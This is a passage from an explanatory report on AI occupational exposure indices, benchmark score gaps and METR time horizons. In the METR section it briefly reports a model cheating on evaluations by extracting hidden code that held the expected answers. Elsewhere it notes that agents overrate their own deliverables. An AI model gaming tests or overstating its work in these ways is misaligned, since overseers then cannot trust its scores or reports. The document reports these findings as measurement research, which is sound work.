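- **The severity of the failures.** An employer can tolerate many dull reports but very few dangerous ones.
- **A human result under the same rules.** This means grading a second professional's work against the first professional's, in the same way as the AI's.
- **A check of any automated judge against people.** The check has to include models as strong as the one in the announcement, because a judge that works on weak models may fail on strong ones.

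GDPval's 2025 results come closest to covering this list. They include severity ratings for one model and a detailed account of the judging, but not a second professional's work on the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of a professional's time at $361 per task across the 220 public tasks, so a second set of deliverables would cost about $79,000, plus grading.

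## What do occupational exposure indices measure?

An occupational exposure index combines ratings of an occupation's tasks or abilities into a single score for how much of its work AI could affect. Researchers choose what to rate, what to ask the raters and how to weight the answers, and a different choice on any one of these can change the number of American workers counted as "exposed" by tens of millions.

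### Indices from before ChatGPT

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published one of the best-known early indices in 2017. They labeled some occupations by their potential for automation and used a machine learning program to estimate the rest. Michael Webb built another index by comparing the text of AI patents with descriptions of jobs. Both indices are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe technology from before chatbots. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared six indices and found that Frey and Osborne's gave its highest scores to physical and clerical jobs, while Webb's gave high scores to physical and scientific ones.

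Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted an older index of their own, called AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), to language models. It rates abilities, not tasks. The original version uses ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities from O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Survey participants rated how closely each application relates to each ability. The exposure of ability j, written A_j, is the sum of its ten ratings. O\*NET also rates how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each ability is in occupation k, and these ratings serve as weights:

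AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

Suppose a job uses only two abilities, oral comprehension with an exposure of 0.9 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 0.1. If their weights (prevalence times importance) are 12 and 4, the job scores (10.8 + 0.4) / 16, or 0.70. If the weights are swapped, it scores 0.30. The score has no natural unit, so it can rank occupations but isn't a percentage of anything.

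For the 2023 version, Felten and colleagues set the weight of every application except language modeling to zero. Telemarketers came first, and 14 of the top 20 occupations were college teachers of various subjects. Only four of the 20 had been in the original top 20, although the two versions have a correlation of 0.979 across all occupations. Two versions can therefore be highly correlated overall and still differ greatly at the top of the list, which is the part people tend to read.

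*Follow the money* (2024) criticizes AIOE because the abilities it uses are too general to refer to specific job tasks. For example, an architect and a judge both need inductive reasoning but use it on very different work. The survey participants also rated only whether an AI application is related to an ability, not how well the AI performs.

### Could AI halve the time?

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead, and theirs became the most widely used index. They count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality. Each task gets one of three labels:

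- **E0:** no exposure, because AI would save little time or make the result worse.
- **E1:** direct exposure, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT would be enough.
- **E2:** exposure only with additional software that someone could build on the model, including software that handles images.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks labeled E1, plus the share labeled E2 multiplied by a weight. Eloundou and colleagues report the score with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and call the results α, β and ζ. They use β by default. Tasks listed in O\*NET as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

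Suppose O\*NET listed ten equally weighted tasks for architects. Three are directly exposed: answering the planning office, writing specifications and summarizing building rules. Four are exposed only with extra software: drawing floor plans, making renders, checking drawings for conflicts and estimating costs. The other three aren't exposed: visiting the site, meeting clients and signing the drawings. The occupation scores 30% if the tasks that need extra software count for nothing, 50% if they count half and 70% if they count in full.

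None of these figures is the share of her job that AI could take over. If the ten tasks took equal time and AI halved the time for all seven exposed ones, she would save 35% of her week. If AI halved the time for only the three directly exposed tasks, she would save 15%. The savings could be larger, since half is the minimum reduction for a task to count as exposed, but she would still be doing or directing every task.

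Based on human raters' labels, only 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model without extra software. The share was about 19% when tasks that needed extra software were given half weight, and up to 49% when they were given full weight.

The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed AI outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4 also rated all 19,265 tasks in the O\*NET database. GPT-4 and the people agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each labeled only about 15% of tasks that way, so random labeling at that rate would have produced about 75% agreement. Their labels had a correlation of only 0.22 on direct exposure, compared with 0.65 on whether a task was exposed at all, including with the help of extra software. Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of the disagreement, so occupation scores are more reliable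 than individual task labels.

### How much should unbuilt software count?

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed the weight on tasks that need extra software and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 50%. They used GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and a new set they produced by having seven open-weight models rate 18,796 tasks after reading recent news and research about AI. They combined the seven models' ratings twice, once with equal weights and once with weights chosen to fit records of how people use Claude.

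| Weight on tasks that need extra software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, equal weights | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million workers | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

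With the 2023 ratings, changing the weight raises the count from about 4% of workers to about 57%, although every label stays the same. Whether exposure seems to have grown or shrunk since 2023 also depends on the weight. Both sets of 2026 figures are higher than the 2023 figures if extra software gets no weight and lower if it gets full weight.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't settle the right weight, because it depends on how much credit someone gives to software that nobody has built yet. Once the software exists, though, data can settle some of the labels. Their 2026 instructions assume an AI system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs, which would have counted as extra software in 2023. Six of the seven models labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. But they labeled only 12% to 24% of tasks as exposed with more software or image understanding,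 compared with 41% in the 2023 ratings.

Some occupations' scores changed a lot in the version fitted to Claude use. Court reporters fell from 0.96 in 2023 to 0.21 and general pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The lower score for pediatricians seems more sensible, since their job consists largely of examining children. But nobody has checked the new labels against the judgment of people in these occupations. The models that assigned the labels are also much smaller than the best AI systems, and Mouchel and colleagues warn that this may make the ratings too conservative.

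### A world index and a catalog of AI tools

In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) present a global index produced for the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO). The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels according to how far AI could automate their tasks. According to Harrington's *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, it draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. Workers took part in the surveys behind it, which partly addresses the complaint that raters don't know the jobs.

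*Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. Clerical workers are among the most exposed. The exposed share rises from 11% of employment in low-income countries to 34% in rich ones, because rich countries have more of the office jobs that score high. But the index's survey data came from Poland, and a bookkeeper in a poorer country may do quite different work under the same job title.

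In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) measured exposure in wages. They matched more than 13,000 AI tools to a list of over 32,000 skills, and counted a skill as automatable if a language model can use existing tools for the relevant tasks. They then weighted each occupation's skills by importance and its work by wages and employment. Tools for office work could cover skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The 2.2% they call the visible tip of the iceberg is the part in technology jobs, not a measure of what companies have adopted.

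To check the index, Chopra and colleagues sorted states into three groups by exposure and three by Claude use, and 69% of states were in the same group on both. Chance alone would match about a third of them. But they ran this check on the 2.2%, not the 11.7%. Claude's users do a lot of coding, so states with many programmers would probably rank high on both measures. The result is weak evidence of the index's accuracy for the administrative and financial work that accounts for most of the iceberg. The index may be too high, because it assumes that a tool that works in one occupation will work in another. But it includes only tools already on the market, so it could also miss what newer models can do.

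### Indices built from conversations with AI

A rater's guess about what AI could do is less informative than a record of someone using it. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, based Microsoft's index on 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They used GPT-4o to match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and apply to many occupations. Each activity that accounts for at least 0.05% of use adds this amount to an occupation's score:

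completion rate × share of conversations in which AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity × the activity's weight in the occupation

If an activity makes up 40% of an occupation's weight, Copilot completes it 80% of the time, and half of the conversations reach a moderate scope, the activity adds 0.16 (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5) to the occupation's score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for what users were trying to do and another for what the AI did, then average the two. The first suggests where AI helps people, and the second suggests where people hand work over to it.

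Interpreters, translators and writers have some of the highest scores. Among the broader groups, media and communication workers score highest, at 0.38. Architects, surveyors and cartographers score 0.17, as do lawyers and judges, which puts both groups below food and beverage servers at 0.20. This is probably because the index uses such broad activities. A waiter and a chatbot both answer customers' questions, but that doesn't mean Copilot can help a waiter much.

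Scores also depend on the 0.05% threshold, so Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using them to compare occupations rather than relying on the absolute numbers. The completion rates are uncertain too. GPT-4o judged whether Copilot had finished each task, and when people made the same kind of judgment on other chat records, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only 0.25. The data are from 2024, so the scores don't cover today's agents.

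In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an index called observed exposure, which combines Claude's usage records with Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings. A task counts only if it was rated as one that AI could speed up and enough people use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if they hand it over completely and half weight if Claude assists them. Anthropic then averages these values across tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

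Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. The score is zero for 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards. Claude covers 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while the potential is 94% according to the 2023 ratings. Potential and use also differ for authorizing drug refills, which is rated fully exposed but which Anthropic hasn't seen Claude do. We can't tell from this difference alone whether the ratings are too high, the law prevents this use, or pharmacists use other software.

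Usage records also don't reliably show which workers use AI, because a company can usually see the task but not the user's job. It therefore assigns the task to the occupation that normally does it. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that 23% were managers, but only 4% of Claude sessions involved management tasks. Managers apparently use Claude for other tasks, such as writing or coding, and an index built from the records counts that use under writers and programmers.

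The survey also asked people how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure for their occupations and lower than the 2023 ratings. People with at least 15 years of experience gave figures about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. They may know more about the hard parts of the job, or they may be reluctant to think a machine could do it. Everyone in the survey already used Claude, so workers who had tried AI and given up on it are probably missing.

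### How far do the indices agree?

Most recent indices agree fairly well on which occupations are more exposed. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Every row except the last compares scores for the same occupations.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues' β and the 2026 ratings fitted to Claude use | 0.85 |
| Eloundou and colleagues' β and Felten and colleagues' AIOE | 0.83 |
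| Eloundou and colleagues' β and Microsoft's index | 0.73, weighted by employment |
| Eloundou and colleagues' β and Anthropic's observed exposure | 0.64 |
| An index from nine AI raters and other generative-AI indices | 0.75 to 0.80, by rank |

The AIOE figure comes from *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), and the last row from *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025). The others are from Mouchel and colleagues and from Tomlinson and colleagues. A correlation of 0.73 means that one index accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.73²), so the two can still differ considerably on a particular job.

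Some of the agreement arises because the indices share data and methods. Nearly all of them use O\*NET, Mouchel and colleagues adapted the 2023 instructions, and observed exposure is always zero for a task that the 2023 ratings rule out. But *Nine Raters, One Index* found similar agreement with indices that didn't rely on a language model's ratings, so a shared AI bias can't fully explain it.

The AI company Cohere (2026) reports that some exposure scores are only weakly or even negatively correlated. This is compatible with the table if the comparison includes older indices or indices for other technologies. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure to robots and exposure to language models were negatively correlated, as one would expect for warehouse and office workers. Scores can differ even between two robot indices. In *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), dentists score high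 on an index of how closely their work relates to robots' capabilities, but near zero on one based only on what robots have already demonstrated.

Exposure indices agree less about the most exposed jobs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares rubric ratings with an index based on simulations. Both methods pointed to jobs that need a lot of reading and writing when everything with at least moderate exposure was counted. For high exposure alone, O\*NET's skill ratings explained 53% of the variation in the rubric scores but less than 9% in the simulation scores. A retraining program for the most exposed workers might therefore choose different people depending on which index it uses.

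The indices also differ on whether well-paid workers are more exposed. Felten et al. and Eloundou et al. found that exposure rises with wages. Tomlinson et al. found hardly any relationship, with a correlation of 0.13, partly because they gave more weight to occupations with more workers.

Exposure indices disagree most about the level of exposure. If tasks that need extra software count in full, the 2023 ratings and the 2026 ratings fitted to Claude use rank occupations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the 2023 ratings give 74.1 million exposed workers and the 2026 ratings give 45.0 million. Switching indices would therefore probably not change whether bookkeepers are rated as more exposed than plumbers, but it might change the percentage of workers counted as exposed.

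### From time saved to jobs lost

Exposure indices are least informative about quality. Eloundou and colleagues require equal quality, which they define as work whose recipient wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped, but their raters only imagine the result. Even if the raters are right, exposure can be 100% while the automation rate is zero, because AI may fail at every exposed task when it works alone. Suppose an architect needs ten hours to draw a floor plan but only four to correct an AI draft. The task is exposed because she saves more than half her time, but the uncorrected draft would fail on the Remote Labor Index.

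Anthropic has tried to account for failures by weighting each job's tasks by Claude's success rate as well as by their importance. It found that this changes which jobs look exposed, though data entry keyers and database architects still rank high. But the success rates come from tasks that people chose to give Claude, and people may avoid tasks they expect it to get wrong.

Raters may also misunderstand the work. The raters for Eloundou and colleagues mostly didn't know which occupation each activity belonged to. The activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" appears under both online merchants and casino cashiers, but a merchant can do it entirely on a computer while a cashier has to count out money to a person at a window.

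Both the ratings and the task lists go out of date. The 2023 scores describe language models from early that year, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticizes other researchers for still using them without repeating the original warnings. O\*NET can be slow to record changes in the work. If architects now spend part of the week correcting AI drawings, that task may not appear on O\*NET's task list for architects for years.

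A more basic problem is that the indices treat a job as a set of separate tasks. When the architect measures a bathroom herself, she may notice a pipe that affects the floor plan. If someone else measures the room and AI draws the plan, perhaps nobody will think about the pipe until the builder finds it. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their analysis would be largely invalid if most work can't be divided into tasks. Work can probably be divided well enough to tell a translator's job from a roofer's, but not to calculate how many translators an agency would need.

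People most often misuse exposure indices by reading them as forecasts of job losses. Felten and colleagues note that AI could either prompt telemarketers during calls or replace them, and that exposure would be the same in both cases. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

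The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines several measures, including Microsoft's, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which accompany its employment projections. According to TechInformed, BLS warns that the categories don't distinguish between AI automating work and AI helping people do it, and that they aren't forecasts of employment or pay. Labor-market records are needed to determine whether employment has fallen in exposed occupations.

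### Why use them at all?

Exposure indices are the only measures that cover the whole economy. Even GDPval covers only 44 occupations, while Mouchel and colleagues rated every task in 923. A government that wants to know where AI might matter for nursing assistants, bus drivers or fishers can use these ratings without waiting for someone to commission and grade tasks from those jobs. The ratings are also easy to repeat, because models produce them and no team of professionals has to judge the results. Mouchel and colleagues' two rounds took about 263,000 model responses, and each model ran on a single graphics processor.

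The ratings also partly predict which tasks people use AI for. The 2023 labels count about 55% of tasks as exposed to some degree, and Anthropic found that these tasks account for 97% of Claude use. People would use a chatbot for text whatever the raters thought, but the raters did identify that work in advance. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that exposure explains some, but far from all, of the differences in AI use between occupations.

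Researchers could make the ratings more informative by testing AI on a random sample of each occupation's tasks. Mertens and colleagues have done something similar for text-based tasks from O\*NET, with experienced workers as judges. Extending this to O\*NET's other tasks would be much harder, because testers would have to provide whatever each task involves, such as a patient, a bus or a roof.

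## Why do these scores differ from saturated benchmarks and from each other?

The scores probably differ mainly because the tests contain different kinds of work and set different pass marks, but researchers have isolated only some of the causes by experiment. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the best scores on three tests: 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. Different models held these records, but that explains little of the gap, because GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting and, according to the Center for AI Safety, 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

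| Possible cause | Evidence that it affects scores |
|---|---|
| Kind of work | Inferred from tests that also differ in other ways |
| Missing context | Experiment on GDPval, inferred for the other tests |
| No chance to ask the client | Inferred |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Measured by scoring the same outputs in two ways |
| Weak setup | Experiments on puzzle games and, on a small scale, on GDPval; inferred for the Remote Labor Index |
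| Training aimed at the benchmark | Inferred |
| Stricter judges | Measured for AI judges against people, inferred for one group of people against another |

### Pictures and sound against text and spreadsheets

Most Remote Labor Index projects produce something to look at or listen to, while GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly call for text or Office files. AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text, and Brand and Burnham think this is one reason for the low score on the Remote Labor Index. SWE-Lancer's results fit that explanation. Its coding jobs also came from Upwork and paid an average of about $670 across the collection, close to the $633 on the Remote Labor Index. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex completed 81.4% of the coding jobs in the same month that the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.2%. The two scores aren't fully comparable, though, partly because a program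 judged the code, while people judged the Remote Labor Index projects.

The type of output required can't explain why APEX-Agents scores were so far below GDPval's. Most APEX-Agents tasks need only a written answer, and they are shorter than GDPval's. Epoch AI's own tasks are also mostly text, data and code, but the leading models fell short of the standard it sets for its staff.

Part of the difficulty may be operating the software. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the Linux desktop that the Remote Labor Index used, so models had to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. When a model used a separate video generator, its deliverable also had the generator's faults, such as inaccurate on-screen text. But AI is getting better at using computers. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill,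 and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Scores for each category of freelance work would help separate these explanations, but 240 projects in 23 categories leave only about ten per category, so one more success would raise a category's score by about ten percentage points.

### Missing context and unanswered questions

When OpenAI's researchers gave models less context by shortening the GDPval requests, the models did worse. But missing context doesn't explain the widest gap in February well, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply all the necessary information. It better explains the scores on APEX-Agents, where the model has to find the right files among irrelevant ones.

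A model can't ask questions on any of the three tests, which may help explain why all three are harder for AI than FrontierMath, where each problem has one right answer and the problem statement contains everything the solver needs. Even a complete brief for a bathroom leaves many choices of taste. If the original designer settled some of them in messages with the client, the evaluator compares a design that reflects those messages with a model's design that doesn't. Since the restriction applies to all three tests, it doesn't obviously explain why their scores differ from each other.

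The gains from feedback on UpBench don't show how much asking questions would help, because the comments came after the first attempt. A better experiment would run the same projects twice, once with a person who answers the agent's questions as the client would and once without.

### Twenty requirements, all of which must be right

Suppose a project has twenty requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently. The model would score 95% on average on a rubric, but it would complete only 36% of such projects (0.95^20).

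| Chance of meeting each requirement | Projects with all twenty met |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

In this simplified model, an increase in the success rate per requirement from about 85% to 96% would be enough to raise the record on the Remote Labor Index from 4.2% in February to 41.3% in November. Real projects vary in their number of requirements, and failures cluster, so the 85% and 96% figures aren't estimates of the models' actual success rates. But they show how a modest improvement on each requirement can greatly increase the share of projects finished.

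Several tests report scores for the same outputs under two scoring rules, so the effect of the rule is well established. On AutomationBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score falls from 68.5% to 41.6% without partial credit.

Still, compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a wrong final answer gets no credit. If a solution took 50 steps and the model could never correct a mistake, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time. More likely, it makes mistakes and catches them. In mathematics, a mistake often leads to a contradiction that the model can notice. Crude prongs on an engagement ring produce no such contradiction, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own deliverables. Compounding probably lowers scores most in work where the model can't tell that something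 is wrong.

### One model, two scores: 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest evidence that setup can change a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports GPT-6 Astra's results with two scaffolds in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

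The two scores come from different effort settings, so they aren't exactly comparable. With both scaffolds at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. The gap was wider at low effort, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in finding the test at fault, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6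 Astra support its conclusion.

ARC Prize still uses the standard scaffold because it allows a fair comparison between companies and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should succeed without special help. The score in the best available setup is more useful to someone who wants to hire an AI system. Published scores can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

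A weak setup is a less convincing explanation for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham learned that when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%, the researchers had already extended the time limit and added software. By July, OpenAI's models were running in Codex, which uses retained reasoning and compaction, and GPT-5.5 still completed only 6.3% of projects. Something else in the setup could have held these models back, but probably not by enough to explain a 70-point gap with GDPval. On GDPval, instructing GPT-5 to inspect its files raised its win rate by only five points.

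### Training on work that a program can check

AI companies may train models on the test's own tasks or close copies of them, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Companies may also concentrate on areas of work, such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. A model can then practice on enormous numbers of problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in those two areas to this method. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, because nobody knows for months whether the choice was good.

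Memorized answers can't explain all the high scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 games that aren't public, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem with no published solution to memorize. Broader training on work whose results can be checked is a more plausible cause of the gap between mathematics and freelance design. It would also explain why models do well at coding jobs that clients paid for.

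But no one outside the companies can test this properly without knowing what the models trained on. The same concern now applies to the Remote Labor Index, even though 230 of its projects are private. Anthropic reports scores on the index when it announces models, which gives the company a reason to train on similar projects. Higher scores from such training would still be real progress if the models also improved at other clients' work.

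### Are the judges stricter?

Scores depend on how the work is judged. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's deliverables as people did. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance on software tasks fell substantially when researchers assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

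Stricter judging probably explains little of the gap between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. Remote Labor Index evaluators may be harsher because they know which work is the AI's, but they also spend much less time looking for faults. GDPval's rule is also demanding, since usable AI work still loses if the expert prefers the professional's.

An experiment could settle the question by having the same panel judge both sets of deliverables under both rules.

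### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on the Remote Labor Index may also be low because its projects are long. They take people 29 hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval tasks. METR's best-known measure is based on the idea that longer tasks are harder for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

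METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it and averaging the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and an AI agent typically finishes the ones it can do several times faster than a person.

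Horizons have grown quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that they have doubled every seven months since 2019, with a possible speedup to every four months in 2024. On January 14, 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that by early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and her forecast already looked much too low.

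The estimates also became less precise, because the models failed fewer and fewer of the tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in January, even after enlarging its task collection, and later labeled estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

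METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

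The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

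### Why the Remote Labor Index doesn't fit

A 40-hour horizon would imply that GPT-6 Astra completes more than half of all tasks shorter than 40 hours. With β at 1, it would have a 78% chance of completing the median freelance project, which took a professional 11.5 hours. It actually completed 20.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

METR's horizon comes mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate a horizon for the freelance projects from its July results, but the method didn't work because success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. If a model completes 15.8% of projects whatever their length, its success rate doesn't cross 50% at any length, so it has no horizon on these projects rather than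 a much shorter one.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. A skilled musician can transcribe music fairly quickly, and a person can easily playtest a real-time game, but current models have trouble with both. Digital art and code can take a person hours and a model minutes. Brand and Burnham noticed that many of the long projects involve a lot of fiddly detail. One project, for a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations, took 60 hours, while a set of interior design renders took 22. The earbuds project is more work, but it isn't necessarily harder for a machine, which doesn't get tired.

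The level curve could also partly reflect the mix of projects in the collection. If most of the short projects were music transcriptions and most of the long ones were websites, success would rise with length even if long websites were harder than short ones. The best July model also had only 38 successes and the weakest had 15, and freelancers reported their own hours. These results rule out a steep fall in success like the one METR finds in software, but they don't show that length makes no difference within one kind of work.

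Even in software, task length doesn't fully determine whether an AI succeeds. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar unevenness in the company's own research work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run the models.

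### A lasting difference or a lag of months?

One explanation is that clean tests measure a different ability from the one paid work requires, so progress on them may never carry over fully. Naam (2026) argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's own data. Naam estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes in Google's, and that benchmarks imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

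These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from METR's measurements. The 80% threshold also greatly shortens the horizon when success depends only weakly on task length. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give to agents are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others, which it might do only when the tasks are very short. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon would be around two hours, judging by the 46% that Udinmwen reports. That is still far below a working week, so a gap between clean tasks and real work remains.

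METR's November update also supports the idea of a lasting difference. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Alternatively, paid work may be on the same path as the saturated benchmarks, some months behind. The best evidence is the tenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index between February and November. Changes in setup are unlikely to explain most of it. The best score on GDPval was 47.6% in September 2025, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index reached a similar number a little over a year later, though the two scales aren't equivalent.

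A score near zero is also weak evidence of a permanent limit. If each project has twenty requirements, a model could go from meeting half of them to meeting 80% and still complete only about 1% of projects. The failures on Epoch's tasks and METR's test designs could hide similar progress.

For projects with a clear brief and a finished file at the end, the evidence of 2026 fits a lag better than a lasting difference. This is much less certain for work that depends on judgment or unwritten knowledge, because companies can't train as easily on results they can't check. If the difference is lasting, the score on the Remote Labor Index should level off as the remaining failures concentrate in certain kinds of project, such as music transcription. If it is a lag, AI should start to complete those projects too, and METR's staff should eventually find an AI-designed test they want to use.

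## When does handing work to AI save money?

Trying AI on a project before hiring a person saves money if the AI succeeds often enough that the fees avoided exceed the cost of running it and checking its work. For a given AI cost, the required success rate falls as the person's price rises, so a client can save money on an expensive project even with a system that usually fails. The client can also lose money by using a system that usually succeeds if a person would have charged little for the work.

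### The break-even success rate

Suppose a client gives a project to an AI system, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. The client always pays for the AI (a) and the check (r). If the AI's chance of success is p and the freelancer's price is H, the expected cost is

a + r + (1 − p)H

Hiring the freelancer straight away costs H, so trying the AI first is cheaper when

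p > (a + r) / H

For a $600 project with $150 of AI spending and $15 of checking, the break-even rate is 165/600, or 27.5%.

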